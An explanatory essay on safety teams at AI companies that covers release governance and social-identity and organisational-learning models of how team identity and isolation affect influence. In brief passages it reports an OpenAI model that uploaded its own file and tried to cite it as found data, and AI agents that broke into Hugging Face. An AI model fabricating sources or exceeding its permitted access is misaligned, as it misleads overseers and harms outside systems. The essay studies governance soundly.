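# Safety teams inside AI companies: their group identity and their influence on release decisions

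## What safety teams do and who decides on a release

A safety team at an AI company works mainly to study, test or limit the dangers of the company's own AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all employ people for this work. The dangers range from a chatbot giving harmful advice to a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or escaping its makers' control.

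These teams work for the company whose products they examine. Their findings matter most in release decisions, when the company chooses whether, when and with what safeguards to put a model into use. Many members took the job because they already worried about the dangers of AI, and over time they can come to see themselves as a separate group with its own view of how careful the company should be. It is an open question whether that helps or hurts them when the company is considering a launch.

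### Kinds of safety team

Research teams work on alignment, which means trying to make models behave as their makers intend, and on noticing when models don't. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded its own file to a hosting site and tried to cite that. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers at the company now report such incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. A lot of alignment research concerns models that don't exist yet, so it may have little bearing on the next release.

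Testing teams work closer to the launch. They feed a model dangerous requests and score the answers. They also do "red-teaming", in which people try to get round the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repetition. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Google DeepMind's use of specialist teams for this, alongside automated tests. Testers have results about a particular model that is about to ship, which researchers usually lack.

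Policy, ethics and responsibility teams write the rules on which uses the company forbids and the commitments it makes to governments and the public. Their leaders may not be researchers. When Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in February 2025, Tom Lue, the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, explained the update in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

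Companies often change how they divide safety work among teams. In late 2023 OpenAI divided it by type of model, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). A Safety Systems team handled existing products such as ChatGPT, a Preparedness team tested the newest models for catastrophic risks, and a Superalignment team worked on future superintelligent models. That arrangement did not last. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this.

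### From the end of training to release

OpenAI's written procedure is the easiest to follow. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

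When OpenAI has trained a new model, staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the automated results leave the panel unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

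A model that crosses the threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, staff describe how the harm could happen, what protects against each route, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones if it finds them insufficient. A "High" model must have adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model, the next level up, must have them while it is still in development.

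The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the panel's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the panel has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the panel's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Only the board of directors, which has a safety committee to review release decisions, can reverse them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the panel.

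The panel has the final say only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole procedure.

These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to them for details of who decides. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but it seems not to have published it yet.

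Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for flaws in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The two decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for deployment can go ahead. The officer therefore shares in the decision, whereas OpenAI's panel only advises on it. It is hard to tell how much influence this gives the officer, because the policy's section on procedures has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive.

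Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint board members, normally hear of the decision afterwards. The company needs their explicit approval only when it believes that AI is creating high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to a risk that competitors create anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

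There is a difference in timing too. OpenAI's staff have to report on every covered model before deployment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever it launches in between, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A smaller upgrade can therefore go out between reports. (The company's original policy also contained a promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts; a rewrite in February 2026 loosened it.)

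Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to determine from outside. Its Frontier Safety Framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and use by the company's own staff. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It urged the company to make clear who has authority to decide and to appoint an executive risk officer. Outsiders can learn roughly what Google DeepMind tests for but not who could stop a launch, so they can't tell from this whether its safety team is strong or weak.

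Google is not unusual in this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median company scored 20% on governance, although a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues warn that what companies do may differ from their published frameworks.

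Outside testers provide a limited check on releases because their access depends on companies' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to some models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026, the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

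These checks can come too late if they apply only to the public launch. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, partly to build the next ones, and that some may never reach the public. Letting staff use a model is therefore also a release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Anthropic's rule is looser in one respect. Once the company determines that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

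### What counts as influence

Formal authority is a written right to approve, delay or block a decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives that right to a safety team as a whole. A team can still have influence, which means that a decision turns out differently than it would have without the team.

The change can be large or small, from a veto that stops the release to a delay that postpones it, perhaps until the team has finished its tests. Work can also be delayed earlier, during training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported such a case in August 2026. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with certain training work until it met new safety requirements, however long that took. The safety team's influence is hard to identify here because the requirements followed a very public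 break-in. OpenAI may have adopted them because its safety staff argued for them or because the break-in was embarrassing.

A team can also get safeguards added. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and so needed stronger protections. In a case like this, some of the influence belongs to whoever got the threshold into the rules before anyone knew which model would reach it.

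A company may also release a model more narrowly, to selected customers or with some functions switched off. The Future of Life Institute points to models that companies judged too consequential to release without tight restrictions, and discusses Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, became available to the public in June 2026. Sometimes the company launches exactly what it had planned despite the safety team's objections.

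An outsider can look up a safety team's formal authority, but its influence is much harder to see because it depends on what would have happened without the team. Suppose a safety team asks for another month of testing and gets it, but the company's servers would not have been ready for a month anyway. Although the team appears powerful, it did not delay the release. At another company, the safety team never objects because product managers know what it would refuse and no longer propose it. That team may have more influence, even though no meeting, memo or announcement shows it.

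The public record probably makes safety teams look weaker than they are, though outsiders can't tell by how much. OpenAI promises to document the panel's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. But its promise of public disclosure concerns major deployments, so it would not have to reveal that it had shelved a model after a warning. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust receive the internal criticism of a Risk Report, while the public gets a redacted version of the report. Successful objections therefore tend to stay private, while a failed one may become public through a resignation and a newspaper story.

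### Identity, isolation, promotion and drift

Subgroup identity is members' sense of belonging to a smaller group within an organisation that has its own view of what its members are like. For example, a tester might tell a stranger who asks about work "I'm on the red team" and mention the company only later. Someone can be strongly attached to both the team and the company.

Isolation means little contact between the team and the rest of the organisation, whether in reporting lines, information, daily work or social life. A team can sit in the middle of the building and still be isolated, for example if it learns the launch date only when everyone else does.

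A promotion moves a team member into a higher post, inside or outside the team, as when a tester becomes the manager who runs product launches. A company raises the rank of the whole team when it has the team report directly to the chief executive, even if no one is promoted.

Drift is a growing gap between the safety team's norms, its shared expectations of how to think and act, and those of the organisation. Suppose everyone at a company considers six weeks of testing normal. Two years later, competitors are shipping faster and the company considers two weeks normal, while the safety team still expects six. The gap has grown from nothing to four weeks, although the team's expectations have not changed. To a product manager who joined last year, however, the team will look like the one that has become extreme.

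Something similar may have happened with pledges to pause development. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger lines. Any employee who still supported the old promise would have ended up further from the company's position without changing their mind, so friction between a team and its company is by itself poor evidence that the team has radicalised.

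There are two rival views of how a distinct identity affects a safety team's influence. One is that it gives members the resolve to object. Testers are more likely to speak up two days before a launch that everyone else wants if they know that close colleagues share their worry and will respect them for voicing it. The other view is that it makes the team an outsider, whose objections executives learn to discount because they can predict them.

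A stronger group identity could make a safety team more likely to object openly and executives less likely to act on its objections. The net effect on releases depends on the size of each change. Suppose a team with a weak identity objects to 40% of the releases that deserve it, and executives act on half of its objections, so that it changes 20% of those decisions. A stronger identity might double the rate of objection to 80%. If executives then act on a quarter of the objections, the team still changes 20% of the decisions. If they act on 40%, it changes 32%, and if they act on only 10%, it changes 8%, fewer than it did with the weaker identity.

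## Theories of why specialist teams form their own identity

People form group identities easily. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told participants that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators" of the number of dots on a page, or sorted them by the flip of a coin. Each participant then divided money or points between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Participants gained nothing personally, yet they tended to favour members of their own group. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that they often cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own received. An overestimator might prefer giving 9 points to a fellow overestimator and 5 to an underestimator over giving each of them 12.

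Psychologists still disagree about why people favour their own group, even when a coin flip put them in it. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes a study in which the bias disappeared once participants knew that their own earnings did not depend on anyone else's choices, which suggests that they had been hoping for favours in return. But in another study the bias persisted even when participants were told that the other group was treating them fairly. The dispute matters less for a safety team than for groups formed by a coin flip, because the team's members share work, colleagues and often a serious fear about the future.

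### How a category becomes an identity

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory starts from the assumption that people want to think well of themselves. Part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to, and they judge a group by comparing it with others. They therefore want their own group to differ from others in ways that reflect well on it. If the comparison is unflattering, they may leave for a better group or try to improve their own group's standing.

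A team defines itself against another group only if its members see the team as part of who they are and the other group is worth comparing it with. Tajfel and Turner expect groups to feel more pressure to distinguish themselves the more comparable they are. A safety team is therefore more likely to define itself against the company's other researchers, who have similar degrees and work on the same models, than against the sales department.

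How much a group favours itself also depends on what is being compared. Turner had 144 male undergraduates discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate the groups' work, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence important for them, favoured their own group more than science students did. Hornsey adds that members of lower-status groups may concentrate on whatever makes them look good. A safety team rarely brings in much revenue, but it can be the most careful group at the company. Its members may therefore come to prize carefulness, and to overrate their judgement of risk more than their judgement of marketing, for example.

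In 1987, Turner and others developed a companion theory, self-categorisation theory, about how people move between identities. A tester can think of herself as an individual, a member of the safety team, an employee of the company or a human being. Which identity is strongest at a given moment depends on how readily it comes to mind and how well it fits the situation. The team identity fits very well in a launch meeting where every tester wants a delay and every product manager wants to ship, but the company identity probably fits better when the same people face a hostile parliamentary committee.

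When people think of themselves as members of a group, they see themselves less as individuals and more as examples of a type. Psychologists call the mental picture of a typical member a "prototype". Members use it to judge how they should think and behave, and their opinions tend to move further in the direction the group already favours. For example, if a company offers two weeks of testing and most members of its safety team privately want about four, they may want five after a team meeting.

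A group's prototype depends on which other groups it is compared with. Hornsey cites a study in which Australians' stereotype of Americans changed depending on whether Iraq was among the countries they were considering. Similarly, a company's staff might see their typical colleague as cautious when they compare themselves with a reckless competitor, and as fast-moving when they compare themselves with a university.

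*Social Identity Theory and the Organization* (Ashforth and Mael, 1989) brought that theory into the study of workplaces. Ashforth and Mael define identification as a perception of oneness with a group and distinguish it from commitment, with which other researchers often confused it. An engineer may work hard for a company because it pays well, without feeling that its failures are her own. They expect identification to be stronger when the group is distinctive and prestigious and when members are very aware of other groups. In 2000 Michael Hogg and Deborah Terry used self-categorisation theory to explain leadership, cohesion and mergers in organisations. They pointed out that for many people a professional or organisational identity may matter more than gender, age or nationality.

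However, employees need not identify mainly with their company. In *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael look back after 35 years and write that they would now focus less on the organisation and more on other targets of identification, which often matter more. One reason may be that companies are too big. According to optimal distinctiveness theory, people want both to belong and to stand out, so those in a very inclusive group look for a smaller one. Joseph's *Social Identification, Group Differentiation and the Nested Group Model* (2002) gives the example of Disneyland. The company calls all its employees "cast members", so the name doesn't distinguish them from one another inside the park. A worker there may instead identify with the ride operators and, at a picnic for ride operators, with the Riverboat pilots.

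### Who joins and who leaves

A safety team can also be distinctive from its first day because of who joins it. In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations grow more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. As Jackson and Chung explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008), similar people apply, the organisation hires those who resemble its existing members, and misfits leave. This can happen without members persuading each other of anything.

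Selection can have a large effect on a team's views. Suppose that a fifth of the technical staff in the AI industry are gravely worried about AI. If they are four times as likely as their colleagues to apply to a safety team, they will make up half of its applicants. If interviewers also hire them at twice the rate, they will make up two-thirds of the team. Suppose also that 10% of the worried members and 20% of the others leave each year, and that the company doesn't replace them. After five years, worried members will make up 78% of the team, even though nobody has changed their mind.

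The evidence that organisations are fairly uniform is stronger than the evidence that they become so in the way Schneider described. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, studied about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed significantly from one organisation to another. But *Do People Make the Place*, which examined which of two job offers people accepted, found only weak support for the attraction step. People who chose one job differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between uniformity of personality and people leaving. A rival explanation is that work also shapes the personalities of the people who do it,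 as Rossetti (2025) describes in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*.

Self-selection is probably stronger in safety teams than these results suggest. The studies measured personality and psychological needs, which an employer can't easily see, but an applicant's worry about AI is likely to come up in the cover letter and interview. The effect of attrition is harder to predict. The most worried members may be the first to resign if they think the company isn't listening, which would make the team less worried over time.

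Jackson and Chung also warn that researchers can mistake a conflict between occupations for a clash of personalities. Occupational groups compete for money and status. If safety researchers and product engineers quarrel over computing power, that competition may explain the quarrel better than their different beliefs about AI do.

### A team inside a company

An executive who finds a team's separate identity troublesome might try to dissolve it. Gaertner and Dovidio recommend roughly this for groups in conflict in their common in-group identity model, which Stone (2007) summarises as removing the boundaries between groups by stressing an identity they already share or encouraging a new one. At an AI company, that could mean dropping the safety team's name, seating testers among product engineers and frequently telling staff that they are one company.

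In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) argue that people who value a subgroup feel its distinctiveness is threatened when someone absorbs it into a larger group, and they defend it. They use this idea to explain the results of two experiments. In the first, 178 humanities and maths-science students made decisions after the researchers emphasised their field of study, their shared status as university students, both or neither. Students showed the least bias towards their own field when the researchers emphasised both identities, and the most when they emphasised only the university. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 135 students.

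Acknowledging people's subgroup identity alongside a shared one can affect how they take bad news from someone in charge. In *Leadership and the management of conflicts in diverse groups*, Huo, Molina and colleagues (2005) gave 161 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a difficult word task. All of them scored 47 points, short of the 50 needed to enter a lottery, and a supervisor of the opposite sex told them so either politely or rudely. Across this and a second experiment, the supervisor's manner affected how students reacted to the decision only when the researchers had acknowledged both the university identity they shared with the supervisor and the gender identity they did not. If safety staff react similarly, a chief executive who has told them to stop thinking of themselves as a team will gain little from courteously explaining a decision to turn down their request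 for a delay.

A strong team identity need not be a problem for management. *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* reports that strong subgroup identity caused difficulties for authorities only among people who identified weakly with the larger group. People who identified strongly with both groups judged authorities mainly by how fairly they behaved. Such people may need "subgroup respect" from the company, which is Huo and Molina's (2006) term for the feeling that the larger group recognises, accepts and values their subgroup.

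How far this applies to AI companies is unclear. In Hornsey and Hogg's second experiment, the way the researchers presented the larger group had more effect on members of subgroups wholly inside it than on members of subgroups that extended beyond it. A safety researcher may have former colleagues and friends at several laboratories and nonprofits, so the relevant identity extends well beyond one employer. Emphasizing that everyone belongs to one company might then have less effect, good or bad. These experiments also measured bias and reactions to authority rather than influence. A company could remove all friction with its safety team by dispersing the members, but also lose their objections.

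### Does a distinct identity weaken or strengthen influence?

The argument that it weakens influence goes like this:

1. A strong subgroup identity makes a safety team visibly different from the rest of the company.
2. Executives come to see people who are visibly different as outsiders.
3. Executives give less weight to a warning from an outsider than to the same warning from an insider.
4. So a team with a strong identity changes fewer release decisions.

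The opposing argument starts with the team's members:

1. A strong subgroup identity gives members colleagues who will back them, so they object more often.
2. Their objections give executives information they would otherwise lack.
3. Executives who have that information sometimes decide differently.
4. So a team with a strong identity changes more release decisions.

The premises have problems whichever effect is larger. These problems are easiest to see in a team that is loyal to the company's mission but opposes its current conduct. Suppose a company has cut its testing from six weeks to two. Its safety team members joined because the founding charter puts safety ahead of speed, and they still believe in the charter.

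This team is different from the rest of the company, but it isn't clear that its members are outsiders, because they can say they are being faithful to what the company stands for. According to self-categorisation theory, people have more influence within a group the more they embody its prototype, and Hornsey notes that leaders choose their words to present themselves as central to the group. The testers are well placed to present themselves this way if employees still think of a typical colleague as someone who takes the charter seriously, but they may not be after two years of hiring people who like to ship quickly.

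*Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of political dissenters, points out that people who challenge their group out of deep commitment can still be seen as disloyal. It compares how dissenters see themselves with how others see them, a comparison it says no earlier work had made directly. In the testing dispute, an executive might overlook the safety team members' loyalty and remember only that the team opposed the last three launches.

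Executives could discount the team's warnings even if they regarded its members as insiders, because an objection carries little information if it comes every time. Suppose one launch in ten is dangerous and the team objects to every dangerous launch. If it also objects to nine out of ten safe launches, its objection raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 11%. If it objects to just one safe launch in ten, its objection raises the probability to 53%. A loyal team that opposes the two-week rule on principle will object to every launch under that rule, so its objections will tell executives very little about any particular model. This is a better reason for discounting the warnings than the one in the outsider argument, and the team can address it by keeping its complaint about the rule separate from its warnings about specific test results.

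The opposing argument is that group identity makes people speak up. The best-known theory behind it is the normative conflict model, from Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*. Normative conflict occurs when someone sees a gap between a group's norms and a better standard. When there is little conflict, people mostly conform. When there is a lot, Packer expects members who identify strongly with the group to dissent, challenging the norm in order to change it, and those who identify weakly to disengage by neglecting their duties, withdrawing or leaving. Packer's laboratory notes in *Research Program* (Group Processes Lab) that dissent usually meets with suspicion and sometimes punishment. It argues that strongly identified members care enough about the group to accept this treatment when they think its norms are harming it.

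*Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance* (Gutworth, 2013) illustrates this with research on Catholics' responses to the sexual abuse of children by priests. Some members left the Church. Others, who identified strongly with it, formed an organisation to change how it was run. They remained loyal to the faith but opposed the institution's conduct, much like the testers with their charter.

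Gutworth also surveyed 147 employed students. Among those who felt attached to their employer, the ones who saw more normative conflict reported more rule-breaking intended to help colleagues, customers or the business. Among those who felt little attachment, the ones who saw more conflict reported more destructive acts, such as putting in little effort or taking property. The students were about 20 on average, and many worked in restaurants and shops. They answered a single questionnaire, so the results can't establish cause. The findings also may not apply to safety teams, because bending a rule for a customer is very different from telling a chief executive to postpone a launch.

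Packer's model supports the optimistic argument less than it first appears to. In the model, dissent comes from identifying with the group whose norms are in question, and in a dispute over a launch that group is the company. The model predicts that a safety team with strong ties among its members and weak ties to the company will disengage. Loyalty to the company isn't enough either, because, as *Loyal rebels* (2017) explains, organisational identity predicts conformity when people see little normative conflict. A separate team can help by maintaining a standard, such as six weeks of testing, by which the company's behaviour looks wrong. The model therefore favours dual identification, in which members get the standard from their team and fight for it because they are attached to the company.

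Even then, the testers may keep quiet just before a launch. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* describes loyal members as torn between keeping the group stable in the short term and changing it in the long term. In its experiments, members who identified strongly with their group became more willing to dissent when researchers put them in a frame of mind that favours long-term goals. Two days before a launch, most people are focused on the launch instead. A loyal team might therefore do better to argue about the testing rule months earlier, and any influence would then affect later releases.

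Some objections give executives new information, such as a test in which the model gave a novice usable instructions for making a pathogen. Others repeat a disagreement that everyone already understands. Even a loyal, outspoken and well-informed team can be overruled, because executives may fully understand a warning and still accept the risk. OpenAI's chief executive has the formal authority to do so.

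### Co-optation

Both arguments treat the team as a source of opposition. The sociologist Philip Selznick described how an organisation can deal with opponents through "co-optation", his word for bringing new people into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that the US government set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the South.

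Co-optation can be formal or informal. In the formal kind, the newcomers get positions and a share of the responsibility but little power. In the informal kind, the organisation gives real power to a group strong enough to demand it, usually without admitting this in public. Selznick found that the Authority had let agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby shape its farming programme. It gained local support, but its policies moved towards the interests of those allies. (Later historians have questioned how much this explains. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the Authority's early years, emphasises political conflict and "ruthless domination".)

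An AI company could co-opt its safety team formally by appointing researchers known for their safety concerns to a committee and mentioning the committee whenever it launches a model. The members' reputations would reassure customers and regulators, and the members would share the blame for releases they had no power to stop. Informal co-optation is more plausible where the researchers have skills that the company can't easily replace. These researchers might win real concessions in private in return for not criticising the company in public.

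A distinct identity could make the team more useful as a source of reassurance. A known critic is more convincing than a salesperson, so the company has a reason to fund the team's papers and praise its independence while ignoring its advice on launches. The team would then have a strong identity but little influence, even if no executive regarded its members as outsiders.

When a safety team stops objecting, outsiders may not be able to see whether it won the dispute or was co-opted by the company. The two cases can be told apart by whether the company changed its practice before the objections stopped. For example, if a team objected to a cut in testing from six weeks to two and the company then restored the six weeks, the team probably won. If testing still takes two weeks and the team now calls that adequate, the company has probably co-opted it, unless better tools have made two weeks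 enough.

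## Models of isolation, promotion and departure

A safety team's views can move closer to the company's, or further away, as members pick up opinions from the colleagues they talk to and as some members leave and their replacements bring their own opinions. Organisational researchers have simulated these processes on computers, mostly to find out how organisations learn. They did not design their models for AI companies, but the models help in working out how isolation, promotion and resignation would each affect a team.

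### Slow learners

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. For each fact, each person is randomly assigned a correct belief, a wrong belief or no opinion. The organisation has a "code", March's term for the beliefs built into its rules, procedures and norms. At the start, the code contains no beliefs about any of the facts.

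In every round, people's beliefs and the code influence each other, but nobody checks a belief against the facts directly. If the code contains an opinion that differs from a person's own, that person adopts it with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate. The code shifts towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, and a larger majority makes the shift more likely. If the code's learning rate is 50%, a majority of one gives a 50% chance of a change, and a majority of three gives 87.5%.

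Eventually everyone agrees with the code, even where it is wrong. March found that the final beliefs were more accurate when socialisation was slow, meaning that people learned slowly from the code, and by far the most accurate when the code also learned quickly from them. The code can improve only by copying people who disagree with it. If a newcomer disagrees with the code on 20 facts, only about 2 of those disagreements survive the first round at a socialisation rate of 90%. At 10%, about 18 survive, which leaves time for the code to adopt the newcomer's correct beliefs.

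March also tried mixing fast learners (with a learning rate of 90%) and slow ones (10%). For any given average rate, the mixed population did better than one where everyone learned at the same speed. Slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, but fast learners got more of the benefit because they quickly adopted whatever the code had gained. This gives individuals little reason to be slow learners. An employee who still disagrees with the official view after two years puts up with the awkwardness, while colleagues who agreed in the first week enjoy the improved rules. A company could get round this problem by paying its safety team to be slow learners.

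However, the simulation's code changes only in response to people who really are more accurate, an advantage no company has. An executive can't look up whether the tester who fears a model is better informed than the product manager who doesn't, least of all about a kind of disaster that has never happened. If executives copy whoever launched the last successful product, a safety team may keep disagreeing for years without the company ever acting on it. March's simulated people also start with random beliefs, so they are wrong in different directions, whereas a team of people hired for the same worry offers the company only one alternative view.

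Replacing people can have some of the same benefits as slow learning. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover made March's code more accurate. The average recruit knew less than the person who had left, but recruits helped because their beliefs were different. Turnover mattered even more when each fact had a 2% chance of changing per round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody had anything new to offer. Replacing about 10% of people per round prevented this. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to March's simulation, also finds that a little turnover helps.

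March warned that the benefit would shrink if the organisation chose recruits who already agreed with its code. A safety team's recruits may disagree with the company's code but agree almost entirely with the team's. They could then keep bringing dissent to the company while the team learned very little from them. In simulations for *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts* (Walker, 2018), letting people change a few beliefs at random worked better than turnover as a source of new ideas. A team might get a similar benefit by asking its members to test unfashionable views.

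### How much contact

The people in March's model influence each other only through the code, so the model can't represent a team whose members talk mostly to each other. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code and let people learn from each other. They simulated an organisation of 280 people (the paper's appendix lists 1,000) in groups of seven. Each person had six contacts and a belief on each of 100 questions. In every round, people looked at the contacts who were performing better than they were and, on each question, had a 30% chance of adopting the majority view among those contacts.

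The problem was harder than March's because beliefs came in blocks of five, and a block earned five points if all five beliefs were right and nothing otherwise. Each belief could take three values, so a person who started with random beliefs had a 1 in 243 chance of getting any given block right.

The researchers varied the share of links that connected people in different groups. They started with nearly isolated groups and replaced links at random until the groups had effectively disappeared. They ran each version 100 times. Performance was highest when random links across groups made up about 10% of all links, or less than one per person. More mixing made the organisation learn faster but settle on worse answers. In a separate test where everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was only about 36.7 out of 100.

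Mixing did harm because people copied the best early answers and lost the alternatives before anyone could combine them. The nearly isolated groups kept their different ideas for a long time, but a group that had solved one block had hardly any way to pass the solution on. When the researchers cut the groups off completely, the average score was close to zero. A few links across groups let each group work something out for itself and still allowed good solutions to spread.

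The three published the work in 2010 as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*. They reported that moderate contact also did best when they varied the problem's difficulty, how fast the world changed and staff turnover. Walker points out that the pattern might still be a by-product of how the model represents learning.

The simulation doesn't show that a safety team should spend 10% of its time with other departments, because all the simulated groups want the same thing and can see who is performing better. A safety team and a product team may disagree about how much risk is acceptable even when they agree on the facts. Fang and colleagues compare their result with advice to separate teams that develop new products, so that the rest of the company doesn't pressure them into conforming. But a product team can come out of isolation with something to sell, while a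 safety team with a warning still has to persuade people it may hardly know to delay a product.

### Hiring, socialisation and turnover

March's model assumes random recruits, although real employers choose theirs. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, first published in 2006, Harrison and Carroll (2021) model an organisation's culture as the combined result of hiring, socialisation and turnover. They find that who joins and who leaves is central to shaping a culture, which researchers can miss if they study only what happens to people inside the organisation.

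*The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002) describes an earlier simulation in which every member could influence every other, and the strength of each tie changed with how similar the two people were. The pattern of influence settled and then stayed roughly stable, even though individuals kept arriving and leaving. If a safety team behaves like this, it could keep its culture after all its founders have gone, and an executive who waits for difficult members to leave may find that the culture stays the same.

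The outcome depends on which people leave. LaPlante (2006), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a version of the model in which two companies merge. Selective hiring, socialisation by managers and "alienation" had the strongest effects on how well the two cultures merged. Alienation is the degree to which employees who don't fit in choose to leave, perhaps because colleagues ignore them or managers give them unpleasant assignments. Carroll urged caution about using this finding as advice because it depends on the model's assumptions. The model also measures success by how uniform the culture becomes, so a company that had driven out the critics on its safety team would count as successful.

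### An illustration of drift

A much simpler calculation shows how contact and hiring combine. It uses invented numbers, with the company's view of how careful to be at 0 and a new safety recruit's view at 1. Each year, contact with colleagues closes a share *c* of the gap between the team's view and the company's. Then a share *r* of the team leaves, and recruits at 1 replace them.

If the team starts the year at a distance *D*, contact reduces this to (1 − *c*)*D*. Hiring then changes it to (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)*D* + *r*. The distance stops changing when this result equals *D*, which happens when *D* = *r*/(*r* + *c* − *rc*). The table gives this settled distance for several combinations of *r* and *c*.

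| Share of the team replaced each year | Isolated team (*c* = 0.05) | Some contact (*c* = 0.2) | Close contact (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

With 20% turnover, an isolated team settles at 0.83 and a team in close contact at 0.33. But a team in close contact that loses 40% of its members a year ends up further from the company than a team with some contact that loses 10%, because people leave before their colleagues have had much effect on them.

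In this example, the distance comes from hiring, and isolation only preserves it. Even a completely isolated team never gets past 1. It would go further only if members pushed each other beyond the views they arrived with, which might happen if discussion moves a group in the direction it already favours. The distance also grows if the company's view moves away from the team's. If competition pushed the company from 0 to −0.5 while recruits stayed at 1, the isolated team would settle 1.25 from the company's view instead of 0.83.

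Ending the isolation would reduce the distance fairly quickly. If the company seated the team at 0.83 among its engineers and raised *c* to 0.5, the distance would fall to 0.53 after one year and 0.41 after two. But the calculation assumes that only the team's views change. If contact also changed the company's views a little, and nothing pulled them back, the company would eventually reach 1, because the recruits keep arriving with the same view. Real companies have competitors, investors and other new employees pulling them back. Still, contact can change the company as well as the team, and the distance alone doesn't show which of them changed.

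### Promotion and resignation

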